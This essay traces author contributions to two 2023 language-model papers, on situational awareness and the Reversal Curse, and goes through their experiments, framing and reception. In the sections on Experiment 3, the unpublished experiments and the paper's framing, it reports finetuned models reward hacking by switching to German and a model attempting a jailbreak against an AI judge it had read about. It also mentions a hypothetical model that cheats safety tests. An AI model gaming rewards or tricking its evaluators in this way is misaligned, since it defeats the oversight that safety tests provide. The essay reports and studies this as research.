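Balesni tested whether finetuned models could state a chatbot's task in response to prompts they had not seen in training. Given enough data, even the smallest models learned to state the task as well as the larger ones, but they improved much less at doing it. A low score in Experiment 1b therefore doesn't mean that the model failed to learn the description.

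### The decision to paraphrase

In a December 2023 talk, Evans called the result of plain finetuning "a complete failure" and said the group had to augment the data to get the test to work. They did this by paraphrasing, so whoever suggested it made one of the most important design decisions in the paper.

Producing the paraphrases was mostly engineering. The group wrote five versions of each description by hand. They gave ChatGPT a random sample of these, asked for 30 more varied sentences, and discarded any that lacked required words such as "German", repeating the process until they had 300 for each of the ten chatbots. They also checked by hand that no paraphrase contained an example of the task. Without this check, the results could have come from imitation, and the experiment would not have tested what Tong designed it to test.

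Berglund and colleagues write only that "we" tried paraphrases, and Evans credited no one in his talk. Berglund and colleagues justify the paraphrases as realistic, because real training data usually contains the same fact in many wordings, while Evans said that a model doesn't really absorb a fact unless the training data presents it in more than one order. One of the published paraphrases, "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", does put the task before the name.

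If paraphrasing was first proposed to make the test more like pretraining, anyone who had thought about that resemblance could have suggested it. If it was first proposed because of word order, the idea was probably connected to the reversal failure that the group noticed during the same project, and the people who discovered that failure are more likely to have suggested it. But Evans was speaking after both papers had appeared and may have been explaining with hindsight why paraphrasing had worked.

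Tong is the strongest candidate because she designed the suite and implemented both versions of the experiment. However, the group probably didn't have the ideas in the order the experiments were published. Experiment 1a used one sentence per chatbot, picked arbitrarily from the five versions written for paraphrasing. This suggests that Tong ran the published 1a as a clean comparison, either after the group had decided to paraphrase or at about the same time. The original failure may have happened in one of the precursors to the suite, which all the authors except Evans and Kokotajlo worked on.

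The group describes the technique as a simpler version of existing methods for augmenting text data, and one of the papers they cite for those methods is about machine translation. Stickland had published several papers on machine translation, according to his CV, so he may well have known the method. That makes him another plausible source, but the record does not show who suggested it.

### Experiment 1c

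In Experiment 1c, the prompt refers to the chatbot by an alias instead of its name, such as "Latent's AI assistant" or an assistant with a 64k context window. The group added 200 documents per chatbot that link its name to its aliases without mentioning its task. The group calls this a "2-hop" problem because the model has to combine two facts, while 1a and 1b need only one.

LLaMA-13B, one of Meta's open models, had the best average score, at 9%. Most scores for individual tasks were close to zero. The main evidence that models could do the task comes from Pangolin, where GPT-3 models given one particular prompt answered most test questions in German. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this, since neither the prompt nor the documents about the alias mention German.

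Stickland implemented 1c and ran the "prompting experiments" for 1b and 1c, which compared differently worded test prompts. These experiments were important because if he had tried only the group's standard prompt, the German result would not have appeared and 1c might have looked like a complete failure. In 1b, adding a worked example from one of the extra chatbots, to hint that the model should act on the descriptions, unexpectedly cut GPT-3-175B's accuracy on one prompt from 34% to 8%.

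No one is credited separately with designing 1c. The simplest reading is that Tong's credit for designing the suite includes it, because the group describes 1c as part of the suite and says she "contributed significantly" to it. Stickland may still have made many of the detailed choices while building it. The idea of identifying a model only indirectly predates the project, since Kokotajlo's 2022 proposal included a test of that kind. The aliases could have come from him, but they are also an obvious way to make Experiment 1b harder.

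Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, describes GPT-3 as much weaker than recent models at reasoning that combines several facts, so the 9% is not a good measure of what models can do now. He also lists later work by Ryan Greenblatt on recent models that do two-hop and three-hop reasoning without writing out the steps. Balesni, Korbak and Evans kept working on the question and published a paper on two-hop reasoning in 2025.

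### Experiment 2

Balesni's Experiment 2 tested whether a model learns which sources to trust. The group wanted to test this because training data contains false and outdated claims about AI systems, so a model could learn accurate facts about itself only if it gave more weight to reliable sources.

The finetuning data described 60 chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included an unattributed description that agreed with one of the two sources. Balesni varied how often it agreed with TechNews and called that percentage TechNews's reliability. He then asked GPT-3-175B what the other 20 chatbots did.

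| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| 90% | 100% | 0 points |
| 75% | 92% | 6 points |
| 50% | 60% | 7 points |

The model strongly favoured TechNews whenever TechNews was more reliable. In the last row, neither source was more reliable, and the model's answers were much closer to an even split. Berglund and colleagues write that the model recalled the more reliable source's answers "in all conditions", but this claim can only apply to the first three rows.

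The result is narrower than those of Experiment 1 because the model only had to state each chatbot's task, not perform it. Stating the task was the easier of the two abilities in Balesni's recall comparison, which may explain why Experiment 2 worked without paraphrases. The group also tried a version in which the model had to act on the more reliable description. They mention in a footnote that the early results were inconclusive, but they don't say who ran this version.

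### Experiment 3

Korbak designed and implemented Experiment 3, a toy version of reward hacking. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model's replies receive scores and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model had to write a one-sentence film review as Pangolin, and the reward for a reply *y* was:

*R*(*y*) = sentiment(*y*) + 10 · is_german(*y*)

The first term is between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more positive review. The second is 10 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. Even a harsh review in German therefore scores at least 10, compared with at most 1 for any review in English. The prompt was in English and did not mention German, so a model was very unlikely to find the larger reward by chance.

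Before the reinforcement learning, Korbak finetuned LLaMA-7B on one of two datasets. The treatment dataset contained descriptions of ten chatbots, including Pangolin. The control dataset was the same except that he removed the descriptions of Pangolin, which were less than 10% of the data. He finetuned five models on each dataset and trained each model ten times with reinforcement learning, which gave 50 runs per condition.

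The control models learned to write increasingly positive reviews and ended with an average reward of 0.95, but they never discovered the reward for German. After 500 training steps, the treatment models replied in German 88% of the time and had an average reward of 9.16. About 8.8 of that came from writing in German, so they had largely stopped optimizing for positive reviews.

This is probably the paper's best causal evidence, because the two groups of models differed only in whether they had read about Pangolin. But the result doesn't require the models to be good at out-of-context reasoning. The descriptions only had to make a German reply likely enough to occur occasionally in training, and the large reward could then reinforce it. Berglund and colleagues similarly write that the descriptions were crucial for finding the reward, but that the models ignored them once training had reinforced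 the behavior.

Korbak's experiment depended on the group's earlier work. Its first stage used essentially the same kind of data as Experiment 1b, and its film-review prompt has the same wording as one the group had tested for 1b. That may be why Tong is also credited with a significant contribution, though the group doesn't specify what she did. Korbak's own contribution was to find a version of reward hacking small enough to run on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a control that showed where the behaviour came from.

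### The unpublished experiments

The situational awareness paper includes none of the experiments credited to Kaufmann and Berglund. The group describes Kaufmann's only as unpublished, and no published experiment can be matched to that credit. Some of Berglund's were going to appear in the Reversal Curse paper, which was then in preparation and is now public.

A results section presents the evidence for a paper's claims, so it leaves out much of the work researchers do in a project. An experiment may be inconclusive, have a bug that makes it impossible to interpret, or be replaced by a better version. It may also work well but answer a question the group has since dropped. Failures usually get published only when they make another result more meaningful. Experiment 1a is in the paper because 1b would be much less interesting without it.

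The group trained its GPT-3 models with settings that had worked well on "a previous, simpler iteration of this task", and did not tune them again for the published experiments. It gives almost no other details about that earlier version. If Kaufmann or Berglund ran it, they saved the others a good deal of work, which would help explain their equal credit with Tong, Stickland and Balesni. But the two may equally have worked on something unrelated to the final suite.

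In his December 2023 talk, Evans described a related experiment in which a LLaMA model was finetuned on text about an AI judge that gives high scores to replies containing a jailbreak, a piece of text that tricks the judge. When asked to write a film review that would score highly, the model tried the jailbreak 4% of the time, compared with 0% without the finetuning. This is closer than Experiment 3 to the danger that motivated the paper, because the model used a flaw in the judge rather than just switching language.

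Evans called these results very preliminary and did not say who had produced them. He mentioned Kaufmann when he introduced the situational awareness paper, but apparently because Kaufmann was in the audience. The jailbreak work may also have begun after the paper was finished, so it can't be attributed to Kaufmann or Berglund.

### Infrastructure and code

All six authors other than Evans and Kokotajlo contributed to the infrastructure for running experiments. The project needed two systems because the group could finetune GPT-3 only through OpenAI's online service but ran the LLaMA models on four or eight high-end graphics processors. Experiment 3 alone took 110 reinforcement learning runs, including ten that started from the original LLaMA model. Each of the seven tasks also needed a grading method, and even a small grading mistake could change a result. In the German task, for example,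 text in capital letters confused the software that identified the language.

The public code does not show how the six divided this work. Stickland describes the repository, *situational-awareness-evals*, as a cleaned-up, minimal version of the original code "without a proper commit history". It has 42 commits, which are saved changes labelled with their author's name, but these mostly record the preparation of the code for release. If Stickland did most of that preparation, counting commits would greatly overstate his share of the original engineering.

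Stickland names the people who made "key contributions" to the original code, and they are the same six. This supports the group's claim that Kaufmann and Berglund helped build the project even though their experiments are missing from the paper. The original repository, if it still exists, could show who wrote the first version of the suite and when the paraphrases appeared. But if Evans had suggested paraphrasing in a meeting and Tong had written the code, the repository's history would show only Tong's name.

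## How the Reversal Curse was found and tested

In the Reversal Curse paper's contribution statement, Berglund and colleagues credit Balesni and Stickland with having "discovered the Reversal Curse" while working on the situational awareness paper. They credit Berglund with the two experiments that provide most of the published evidence.

"Discovering" the Reversal Curse could mean noticing that a model fails at something it should manage, realising that the failure is general rather than a quirk of one dataset, or designing an experiment that would have disproved the general claim if it were false. Balesni and Stickland noticed the failure, and Berglund designed the main test. Nobody is individually credited with realising that the failure was general.

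### Noticing the failure

The contribution statement uses the same wording for Balesni and Stickland, so it's unclear whether they noticed the failure together or separately. Balesni describes himself as a co-discoverer, which fits either possibility. He also describes himself as a MATS scholar working with Evans, although MATS doesn't name him as one for either paper. If he is right, both people who noticed the curse were MATS scholars.

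The group probably noticed the Reversal Curse before 28 June 2023. They consulted IMDb's list of celebrities that day, and the list is useful only for testing whether models can reverse facts about real people.

The first published description of the Reversal Curse is in the situational awareness paper, in a list of limitations and ideas for future work. Berglund and colleagues had found that paraphrasing helped models and wanted to know why. They note that a model finetuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not predict his name after the words "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". More generally, they claim that training a model on *a* = *b* does not raise the probability it gives to *b* = *a*. They suggest shuffling the order of items in training data, much as image researchers add altered copies of their pictures.

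Someone had therefore recognised by 1 September that the failure was general, but the group writes only "we", without saying who it was, and gives no numbers. The general claim needed much more evidence than the original observation. A model finetuned on a few sentences can fail because it trained too briefly, the learning rate was wrong or the test prompt was odd. Ruling these out takes experiments, and Berglund was already running experiments for the second paper by then. He may well have helped to recognise that the failure was general, as well as to test it.

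### What the authors wrote on LessWrong

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) posted their paper's introduction on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, on 23 September. Several of the replies to readers there are theirs, and these are the closest thing to an informal account of how the paper came about.

In a reply under the post, Evans wrote that "we" discovered the curse during a project on what models can infer from their training data when the premises aren't in the prompt. He did not name Balesni or Stickland. In his talk that December, he again did not say who discovered it, and introduced the result as coming from "a paper from my group in the summer".

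Evans was answering a reader, gwern, who doubted that the failure mattered. Gwern argued that if it doesn't hurt performance on anything people want from a model, it may only show that logical symmetry is a poor standard for judging models. Evans replied that he was less interested in this particular failure than in which inferences models can draw from training data. He added that a model used for new scientific research might need facts that are too recent or too neglected to appear in both orders.

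Evans also called the curse "a basic result once you start exploring this space" and said that two other projects had independently found it in some form. On this view, it took less insight to notice the curse than to choose to study this kind of inference. But Evans wrote that he had asked a number of AI researchers about the question before publication and that many were surprised. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, was not surprised, because he thought of the model as having a look-up table from A to B, with no reason for it to contain a second entry from B to A.

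Those conversations are the clearest evidence of what Evans did to establish the finding. They suggest that he helped judge whether it was new and interesting, but not that he was the first to think it was.

The other author replies come from a deleted account, which the forum now labels "anonymous". They are almost certainly Berglund's, because the post's current byline lists "Deleted user" followed by the other six authors, and an older copy of the forum lists the post under the account lberglund. The forum may label other deleted accounts the same way, but these replies refer to "our paper" and explain how the group trained its models.

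Berglund's replies are mostly about the experiments. A reader asked why the group hadn't tried the seemingly obvious fix of training on reversed text. Berglund agreed that it would probably work but said the group had been looking for counterexamples to the curse rather than ways around it. A counterexample would be a model that infers "B is A" without having seen any document in which B comes before A, and training on reversed text would give the model such documents.

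Another reader worried that the research would mainly help companies build more capable models. Berglund thought it was worth publishing because it showed how models differ from people. He doubted that it would advance capabilities much, because if the Reversal Curse were a serious obstacle, it would probably have attracted attention earlier. He did not explain who had first seen the failure or how he came to lead the paper.

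No detailed account by Berglund, Balesni or Stickland of how the Reversal Curse was found is known. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, by contrast, a researcher explains how a team found that models finetuned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, and attributes much of the discovery to luck. A similar account of the Reversal Curse would probably settle whether Balesni and Stickland were checking for reversal on purpose or noticed it while debugging something else.

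### Credits and results

| Experiment | Original order | Reversed order | Designed and implemented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: invented people, name first in training | 50.0% | 0.0% | Berglund |
| 1: invented people, description first in training | 96.7% | 0.1% | Berglund |
| 2: real celebrities and their parents | 79% | 33% | Berglund |
| 3: instructions for answering questions | Above 80% | Below 7% | Balesni and Stickland (initial version) |

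The results are for GPT-3-175B in Experiment 1, GPT-4 in Experiment 2 and Llama models in Experiment 3. In Experiment 2, "original order" means naming a celebrity's parent. The group did no finetuning in that experiment, so the label describes only the order of the questions.

All the authors except Evans contributed to the infrastructure. Kaufmann isn't credited with a particular experiment. Tong implemented an unpublished ablation of Experiment 2, but the group doesn't say what she changed or found.

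### Experiment 1: invented people

Berglund's first experiment needed facts that the models could not already know, so the group had GPT-4 generate names with matching descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They assigned these pairs at random to three sets of 30. During training, the name always came before the description in one set and after it in another. The third set presented each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The group used 30 wordings of each fact for each order, which produced 3,600 short training documents.

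The set of 30 facts stated in both orders was meant to help the models, which might learn from it that facts can generally be reversed and apply this to the other 60. The extra chatbots in Tong's test suite had a similar purpose. Berglund's design also used paraphrases, as Tong's had, but these always kept the original order. If even one had put the description before the name, the model would have seen the answer it was supposed to infer.

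The group tested each fact with ten new prompts. Models did well when the prompt matched the order used in training and failed almost completely when it didn't. In the original order, they scored 96.7% when the answer was a name and 50.0% when it was a description, partly because grading required an exact match, which is easier for a name than for a long description.

Even if a model scored zero, training might have made the correct name slightly more likely without making it the most likely answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same training data. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three finetuning runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the twelve runs with either of two statistical tests.

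In eleven of those twelve runs, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. This makes it less plausible that the models had learned a little and the sample was too small to show it. It isn't evidence that training pushed models away from the right answer, since the differences were not significant and all the runs used the same 30 facts.

The group tested whether changing the training setup would let the models answer in the reversed direction. They tried 20 combinations of training settings on the smallest GPT-3 model and 12 on Llama-7b. They also trained the smallest GPT-3 model on a dataset of about 40,000 documents, with 100 facts in each set and 100 wordings of each fact. It still scored zero in the reversed direction, though they ran this only once. With Llama-7b, they tried prompt tuning, which trains a short added input instead of the whole model. This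 didn't help either, but they tested it on only one fact.

The models could reverse the same statements when they appeared in the prompt. After three worked examples, the smallest GPT-3 model reversed about 97% of facts in one direction and all of them in the other. The three larger models made no mistakes.

Some readers on LessWrong objected that "A is B" often can't be reversed. For example, "the apple is red" does not mean that red is the apple. Evans referred one of them to the design of Experiment 1, where each description is meant to fit only one person. The objection is valid for the slogan "A is B" but doesn't apply to this experiment.

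Another reader mentioned an outside experiment in which a model seemed to reverse an invented fact about Tom Cruise, supposedly because its author had trained on whole sentences instead of only their second halves. Berglund replied that the group had trained on whole sentences too. He also pointed out that an experiment with just one name can't show whether the model has connected the name to the description or has only become more likely to output "Tom Cruise" in general. The comparison with random names in Experiment 1 avoids this problem, because the model was trained on all of those names.

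### Experiment 2: real celebrities

In Experiment 2, the group tested whether the curse also affects facts that people might really ask about. They asked GPT-4 for the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb and obtained 1,573 of a possible 2,000 child-parent pairs (79%). They then gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for a child.

The 79% and 33% figures are shares of different totals. The 79% is out of all the parents the group asked about, while the 33% is out of only those GPT-4 had already named. On those 1,573 pairs, GPT-4 scores 100% in the original direction by construction, so the usual comparison of 79% with 33% understates the gap.

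The group scored the reversed questions generously. Because GPT-4 might correctly answer a prompt to "name a child" of the parent with a brother or sister of the celebrity, the group asked each question ten times and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once. If GPT-4 gave the celebrity's name only one time in ten, the question would still have had about a 65% chance of counting as a success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The 33% is therefore not the chance that GPT-4 would give the right answer on a single try.

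The group also gives a lower figure, 28%, in a note to one of the paper's graphs, and Berglund, Tong and colleagues repeat it in the forum post. They don't explain the difference. The 28% may be the average over the ten attempts, which is how they scored GPT-3.5 in the same graph. That average can't be higher than the share of questions with at least one success, so the two numbers are compatible.

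There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. The prompt included an example in which the assistant answers "I don't know" when asked about someone's mother, and the group warns that small changes to the prompt could raise the score. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which could make it refuse to answer questions about a celebrity's parents. The group therefore tested Llama-1 models without such training, and these were also much better at identifying the parent than the child.

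The paper's most famous example, about Tom Cruise's mother, was a poor choice. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, commented that people refer to her by different names, which could make the reversed question harder for an unrelated reason. Berglund agreed and said the group hadn't known about the problem when they published. According to a note in the forum post, GPT-4 could also sometimes answer the question with a different prompt. Greenblatt thought most of the other examples worked, so the problem affects this example more than the overall result.

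Experiment 1 is the stronger evidence because its training data is known, but Experiment 2 made the finding easy to explain and easy for people to test themselves.

### Experiment 3: instructions

Balesni and Stickland's experiment used instructions instead of facts about people. One dataset contained instructions of the form "Answer *question* with *answer*", and the other contained "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". One question was about the speaker's favourite childhood book, and its answer was *Charlotte's Web*. Each dataset had 1,100 pairs of questions and answers. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, to teach the model to follow the instructions. The group tested the model on the remaining 100.

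Both datasets used the same test, in which the model saw a question and had to give the answer. Only the order in the training instructions differed. This makes the result easier to interpret than Experiment 2's, where naming a parent and naming a child may differ in difficulty for many reasons. The result also shows that the failure isn't limited to sentences with "is".

Three sizes of Llama model scored above 80% when the question came first in the instruction and below 7% when the answer came first. A score of 7% is still higher than a model would get by picking one of its trained answers at random. Berglund and colleagues think the models were giving trained answers that fit the topic of the question, and some happened to be right. Longer training didn't help, as the score kept fluctuating between 0% and 7% over 20 passes through the data.

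Experiment 3, the last in the paper, may be the closest to how Balesni and Stickland found the curse. It tests whether a model can follow an instruction it has seen only in training, the central question of the situational awareness project. It also mixes instructions with examples of some of them in use, as Experiment 1b did with its extra chatbots. If Balesni and Stickland were working on an early task like this and some instructions happened to put the answer first, they would have seen accuracy collapse only for those instructions. This is a guess, but it would explain why they also built this experiment.

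The credit for the "initial version" implies that someone later changed it. The paper doesn't say who did, or how much of the published experiment was new. Balesni and Stickland may have revised it themselves, or Berglund may have taken it over when he put the paper together.

### The decision to write a second paper

The group does not record who decided that the failure deserved its own paper. They had decided by August, when they cited the paper as a manuscript in preparation. The IMDb list suggests that someone took the idea seriously by late June, but Berglund could have begun Experiment 2 as a side test for the situational awareness paper. Evans managed the project and would normally have had to agree to a separate paper, but he may not have proposed it. Balesni or Stickland could have argued for it after seeing the failure, or Berglund could have done so after his attempts to remove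 it achieved little.

It is also unclear why Berglund led the paper when two other people had discovered the Reversal Curse. The most likely reason is that he designed and ran the main experiments, and researchers often list first the person who did most of the work. The experiments were small enough for one person to take on. Experiments 1 and 2 each cost about $100 in OpenAI fees, and much of the infrastructure probably existed from the earlier project.

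Berglund may also have had more time, since Balesni and Stickland each had experiments to finish for the situational awareness paper, and Stickland started a new job in August. If they handed him the idea for these reasons, his position as first author reflects how the group divided its work that summer as much as who had the idea.

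## Who wrote, framed and managed the papers

Berglund was one of the two main writers of the Reversal Curse paper, which may be another reason he was its first author. He has no writing credit on the situational awareness paper. Evans is the only author with a major writing credit on both papers.

| Author | Situational awareness paper | Reversal Curse paper |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | Primary writer | Contributed significantly |
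| Berglund | None | Contributed significantly |
| Stickland | Contributed significantly; drafted section 3 and the appendix | None |
| Kaufmann | Contributed | Feedback; helped design two figures |
| Korbak | Drafted section 3.1.4 | Feedback; helped design two figures |
| Balesni | None | Feedback; helped design two figures |
| Tong | None | Feedback |
| Kokotajlo | None | Not an author |

### Writing credits

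Section 3 of the situational awareness paper describes all the experiments, so Stickland drafted most of the account of what the group did. Berglund and colleagues do not name who drafted the introduction, the definitions or the discussion. Evans, the primary writer, most likely wrote those parts, which explain why the experiments matter.

Stickland is credited for "the appendix", which contains extra results, the formal definition of situational awareness, and a discussion of how it could arise during pretraining. Either Stickland drafted the definition and discussion using concepts that came mainly from Evans and Kokotajlo, or the credit refers loosely to the experimental parts.

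Korbak's credit for section 3.1.4 is odd because, in the published paper, that section describes Experiment 1c, which Stickland implemented with Tong's help. Korbak's experiment, Experiment 3, is in section 3.3. He may have written up an experiment that wasn't his, or the group may have renumbered the sections after listing the credits.

In the Reversal Curse paper, Berglund and colleagues say that Berglund and Evans each "contributed significantly to writing the paper", but they don't say who drafted which part. Kaufmann, Balesni and Korbak helped design the first two figures, which show the Tom Cruise example and how Experiment 1 works. "Helped" suggests that someone else also worked on the figures, probably Berglund or Evans. Berglund and colleagues don't say who chose the Tom Cruise example.

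### A finetuning result as an early warning

The main result of the situational awareness paper is that a model finetuned on many paraphrases of a description can sometimes act on it without seeing an example. The group could have presented this as a finding about knowledge editing, the study of how to change the facts a model has stored. They note in their review of related work that researchers in that field usually consider finetuning a weak method, and that paraphrases made it work much better. With that emphasis, they could have kept Experiment 1 almost unchanged and not mentioned safety tests.

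Berglund and colleagues instead began with a model that passes its safety tests but causes harm after release. Their first figure shows an example, which they label hypothetical, of a model trained on academic papers, Wikipedia articles and tweets about jailbreaks that uses one to trick an automated judge. They also compare the danger to train-test contamination, in which test material leaks into the training data. In their scenario, the leaked material is a description of the test, and the model has to understand it well enough to exploit it.

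With this framing, the group presented a modest result as part of an effort to forecast situational awareness. But they did not predict how large a model must be to become situationally aware, and described the work only as a foundation for such predictions.

In their discussion of future work, they speculated that larger models might store goals and plans in a very compact form, which would let the models plan without writing anything down. They also sketched a test for deceptive alignment, in which researchers would finetune a model on examples of good behaviour and then see whether it misbehaved on subtly different inputs. None of the experiments tested these ideas.

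After publication, one of the authors explained that the group had framed the paper around situational awareness, rather than out-of-context reasoning alone, to encourage more research on it. The author expected the framing to confuse people who only skimmed the paper.

At least one reader took the paper's safety argument as support for leaving writing about alignment out of pretraining data, because descriptions of safety tests might help models cheat. An author replied that this could conflict with using AI to do alignment research, and that a filter would probably miss some of the material. This exchange probably would not have happened if the paper had been about knowledge editing.

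### A recall failure as a failure of logic

The group gave two reasons why the Reversal Curse matters. One is about logical deduction. Identity is symmetric, so if A = B, then B = A. If Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany, then the ninth Chancellor of Germany was Olaf Scholz. A model that learns the first statement but can't produce the second seems to have missed a very simple deduction.

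Berglund and colleagues call this a simplification. Training teaches a model to predict what people would write, which isn't always what is true. A model might therefore infer the reversed statement but not produce it when prompted.

Their other reason avoids this problem. It is about meta-learning, or learning from data how to learn from further data. People often state the same fact in both orders, so a statement in one order makes the reversed statement more likely to appear somewhere else. The group put this formally. Take names and descriptions that appear in the training data *D*, and pair them at random. Let *n* = *d* and *n′* = *d′* be two of these pairs. If the statement *n* = *d* appears in *D*, then:

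*P*<sub>D</sub>(*d* = *n*) > *P*<sub>D</sub>(*d′* = *n′*)

A good meta-learner would learn this pattern and, after training on "*n* is *d*", give a higher probability to "*d* is *n*", even without any knowledge of logic. The models in Experiment 1 showed no detectable increase.

A reader of the forum post by Berglund, Tong and colleagues objected in the comments that the absence of a statement is also evidence. If the training data contains "A is B" but never "B is A", a model has some reason to think that people don't say "B is A". The finetuning data in Experiment 1 strengthens this objection because only 30 of the 90 facts appeared in both orders, so a model trained only on this dataset could reasonably have concluded that most facts appear in only one order. But the models had also been pretrained on a huge amount of ordinary text, where the group expected reversed facts to be common.

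Evans described the finding more cautiously on the forum than the group had in the paper. He wrote that by "logic" he had also meant inductive and probabilistic reasoning, such as inferring from results scattered across many documents that a coin is biased. He also guessed that people learn facts in one direction too, and remember them in both because they repeat them to themselves in both orders. The paper instead opens with a person who learns a fact and can easily answer the reversed question. It later discusses evidence that people find backward recall harder, but the group says it knows of no human failure as complete as the one in Experiment 1.

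The paper's title also claims more than Experiment 1 alone can support, because it refers to models "trained" on a fact and the group only finetuned them. One reader thought the experiment showed a limitation of finetuning more than of the models. An author replied that pretraining would probably give similar results, and cited a study by Roger Grosse and colleagues. They had estimated how much individual training examples influence the output of models with up to 52 billion parameters, and found that examples in the same order as the prompt had far more influence than examples in the reverse order. This is good support for the broader title, but it came from outside the group.

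### The name and the lead example

In the situational awareness paper, Berglund and colleagues called the failure the "Curse of Reversal" and cited the unfinished second paper as "The curse of reversal: Llms trained on a=b, fail to infer b=a". One author used the name "the Reversal Curse" in a forum comment before the second paper came out, so the group probably settled on the new name in late August or September 2023.

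In the rest of the title, "fail to infer" became "fail to learn", which fits the meta-learning argument better, and the equals sign became "is", which is easier to read but much less precise. Gwern, the reader who doubted that the failure mattered, wrote that his last ten tweets containing "A is B" used "is" in ten different senses.

The group used Olaf Scholz as its lead example in the September preprint and in the abstract for a NeurIPS workshop that year. By the time Berglund and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR in 2024, they had replaced him in the abstract with Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman to travel to space. The group gives no reason for the change, but she may be a better choice because identifying Scholz from his description depends on which German chancellors one counts.

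The group made a more important change to the abstract by removing both references to a failure of logical deduction. It kept the claim that models don't generalize a common pattern in their training data, and added that models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. These changes address some of the objections readers had raised on the forum. The group may have been responding to those readers, to ICLR's reviewers or to its own doubts.

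No source identifies who chose either version of the title, the new example or the revised wording. Evans and Berglund are the most likely candidates because they did most of the writing, but any of the four authors who gave feedback could have suggested these changes.

### Management

Evans managed both projects, and Kokotajlo co-managed the first half of the situational awareness project. The group doesn't explain how the two divided the work or when the first half ended. The group had to decide which results to develop, leave out or save for another paper.

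Evans managed the situational awareness paper and was its primary writer, so he had a good deal of influence over the choice of experiments to support its argument. He shared the writing of the Reversal Curse paper more evenly with Berglund, who knew its main experiments best.

### The information hazard review

An information hazard review checks before publication whether spreading true information could create risks, for example by helping someone cause harm, and considers whether to withhold or change anything. Berglund and colleagues credit Balesni and Evans with contributing to one for the Reversal Curse paper. They don't say what the review covered, what it found or whether anyone outside the group took part. Balesni and Evans were both authors of the paper, and Balesni had helped discover the failure it describes, so their part in the review wasn't independent.

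The obvious risk was that the paper would help companies build more capable models. Berglund addressed this in the discussion under the forum post, though he was speaking for himself and isn't credited with the review. He argued that a serious obstacle would have attracted attention earlier, and pointed out that training data often presents facts in both orders. He also thought that models such as BERT, which use the text on both sides of a missing word, probably don't have the problem, so companies could already have switched to them if fixing it were very valuable.

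Berglund may have somewhat underestimated this risk. A later comment under the post describes 2024 research in which training on reversed text reduced the Reversal Curse and, according to the researchers, also improved ordinary performance. But several readers had suggested reversed training within days, so it was obvious to try once people knew about the failure.

Experiment 2 also raised a privacy question because it used the names of celebrities' parents. The group argued that the names were already public, since GPT-4 had supplied them and a simple Google search could identify the parents. It isn't clear whether the review covered this question. The situational awareness paper's credits don't mention a review, though the group may have done one without recording it.

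### Outside support

Both papers acknowledge support from the same four organisations. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided hardware, which the group probably used for the Llama models. OpenAI provided credits for its paid service through its Researcher Access Program. Open Philanthropy partly funded both projects, and SERI MATS gave "extensive support" throughout.

The scholars and collaborators could therefore run experiments on GPT-3-175B without their own access to a model of that size, but they depended on a service they couldn't inspect. One forum reader warned that OpenAI could change its finetuning method at any time, which would make experiments like these hard to reproduce.

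The group also thanks 17 people for comments on each paper, with four people commenting on both. The papers relied on earlier work by several of them, including Ajeya Cotra and Sören Mindermann, who commented on the situational awareness paper, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, David Krueger and Grosse, who commented on both.

According to Evans, two other projects had independently found the Reversal Curse in some form. Krasheninnikov, Krueger and Grosse were connected to those projects, so they were unusually well qualified to judge the claim. The group doesn't record what any of the commenters suggested, so their influence on the framing is unknown.

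### Public presentation

Evans was the main public representative of both papers. The group's forum posts linked to discussion threads on his Twitter account, and he presented results from both papers in his December 2023 talk. Berglund helped defend the Reversal Curse paper on LessWrong.

The group presented the Reversal Curse paper at two NeurIPS 2023 workshops, one on failures of large models and the other on attributing models' behaviour to its causes, and then as a poster at ICLR. The listings don't name a presenter for any of these events, so Berglund or another junior author may have done more of the public work than the online record shows.

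The Reversal Curse paper also attracted attention outside AI research, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution linked to it. One forum commenter thought the work was "a bit too half-baked" for so much discussion, because nobody had yet checked whether training on reversed text would fix the problem.

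## Mentors' agenda or scholars' initiative

The group credits Evans and Kokotajlo with the key concepts and six other people with the experiments. These credits don't establish whether the scholars carried out the mentors' agenda in both papers or found the results themselves within a broad topic the mentors supplied.

### The case for the mentors' agenda

The argument has three premises:

1. Evans and Kokotajlo supplied the key concepts of the situational awareness paper.
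2. Evans managed that project and was its primary writer, so he had the most say over which results the group pursued and what it took them to mean.
3. The Reversal Curse paper grew out of the situational awareness paper.

If all three are true, the mentors' choice of question led to both papers, because without it the scholars would have worked on something else in the first half of 2023.

One objection to the premise about concepts is that a concept doesn't determine an experiment. Cotra and Ngo had already written about situational awareness, and their readers could have built a test for it but mostly didn't. The group made the question testable by moving to out-of-context reasoning, and nobody has said who proposed that. If a scholar did, the mentors supplied the paper's motive but not its method.

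Evans was at least well placed to bring the topic himself, because he had known two of the people behind these ideas for years. On his website, he lists Ngo and David Krueger among the people he has mentored, Ngo in 2018 and Krueger in 2016. Ngo co-wrote the paper that the group cites for its risk scenarios, and Krueger co-wrote the one from which it took the term "out-of-context". This doesn't show that Evans discussed the ideas with either of them.

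The premise about management is true but may prove little, since a manager can steer a project or mostly choose among what other people bring. Evans lists ten mentees for 2023 and an eleventh for 2022–2023. Three of them, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Alex Chan and Alexa Pan, co-wrote a separate paper with him that year on detecting when language models lie. With so many people to supervise, he can't have been closely involved in every decision on every project.

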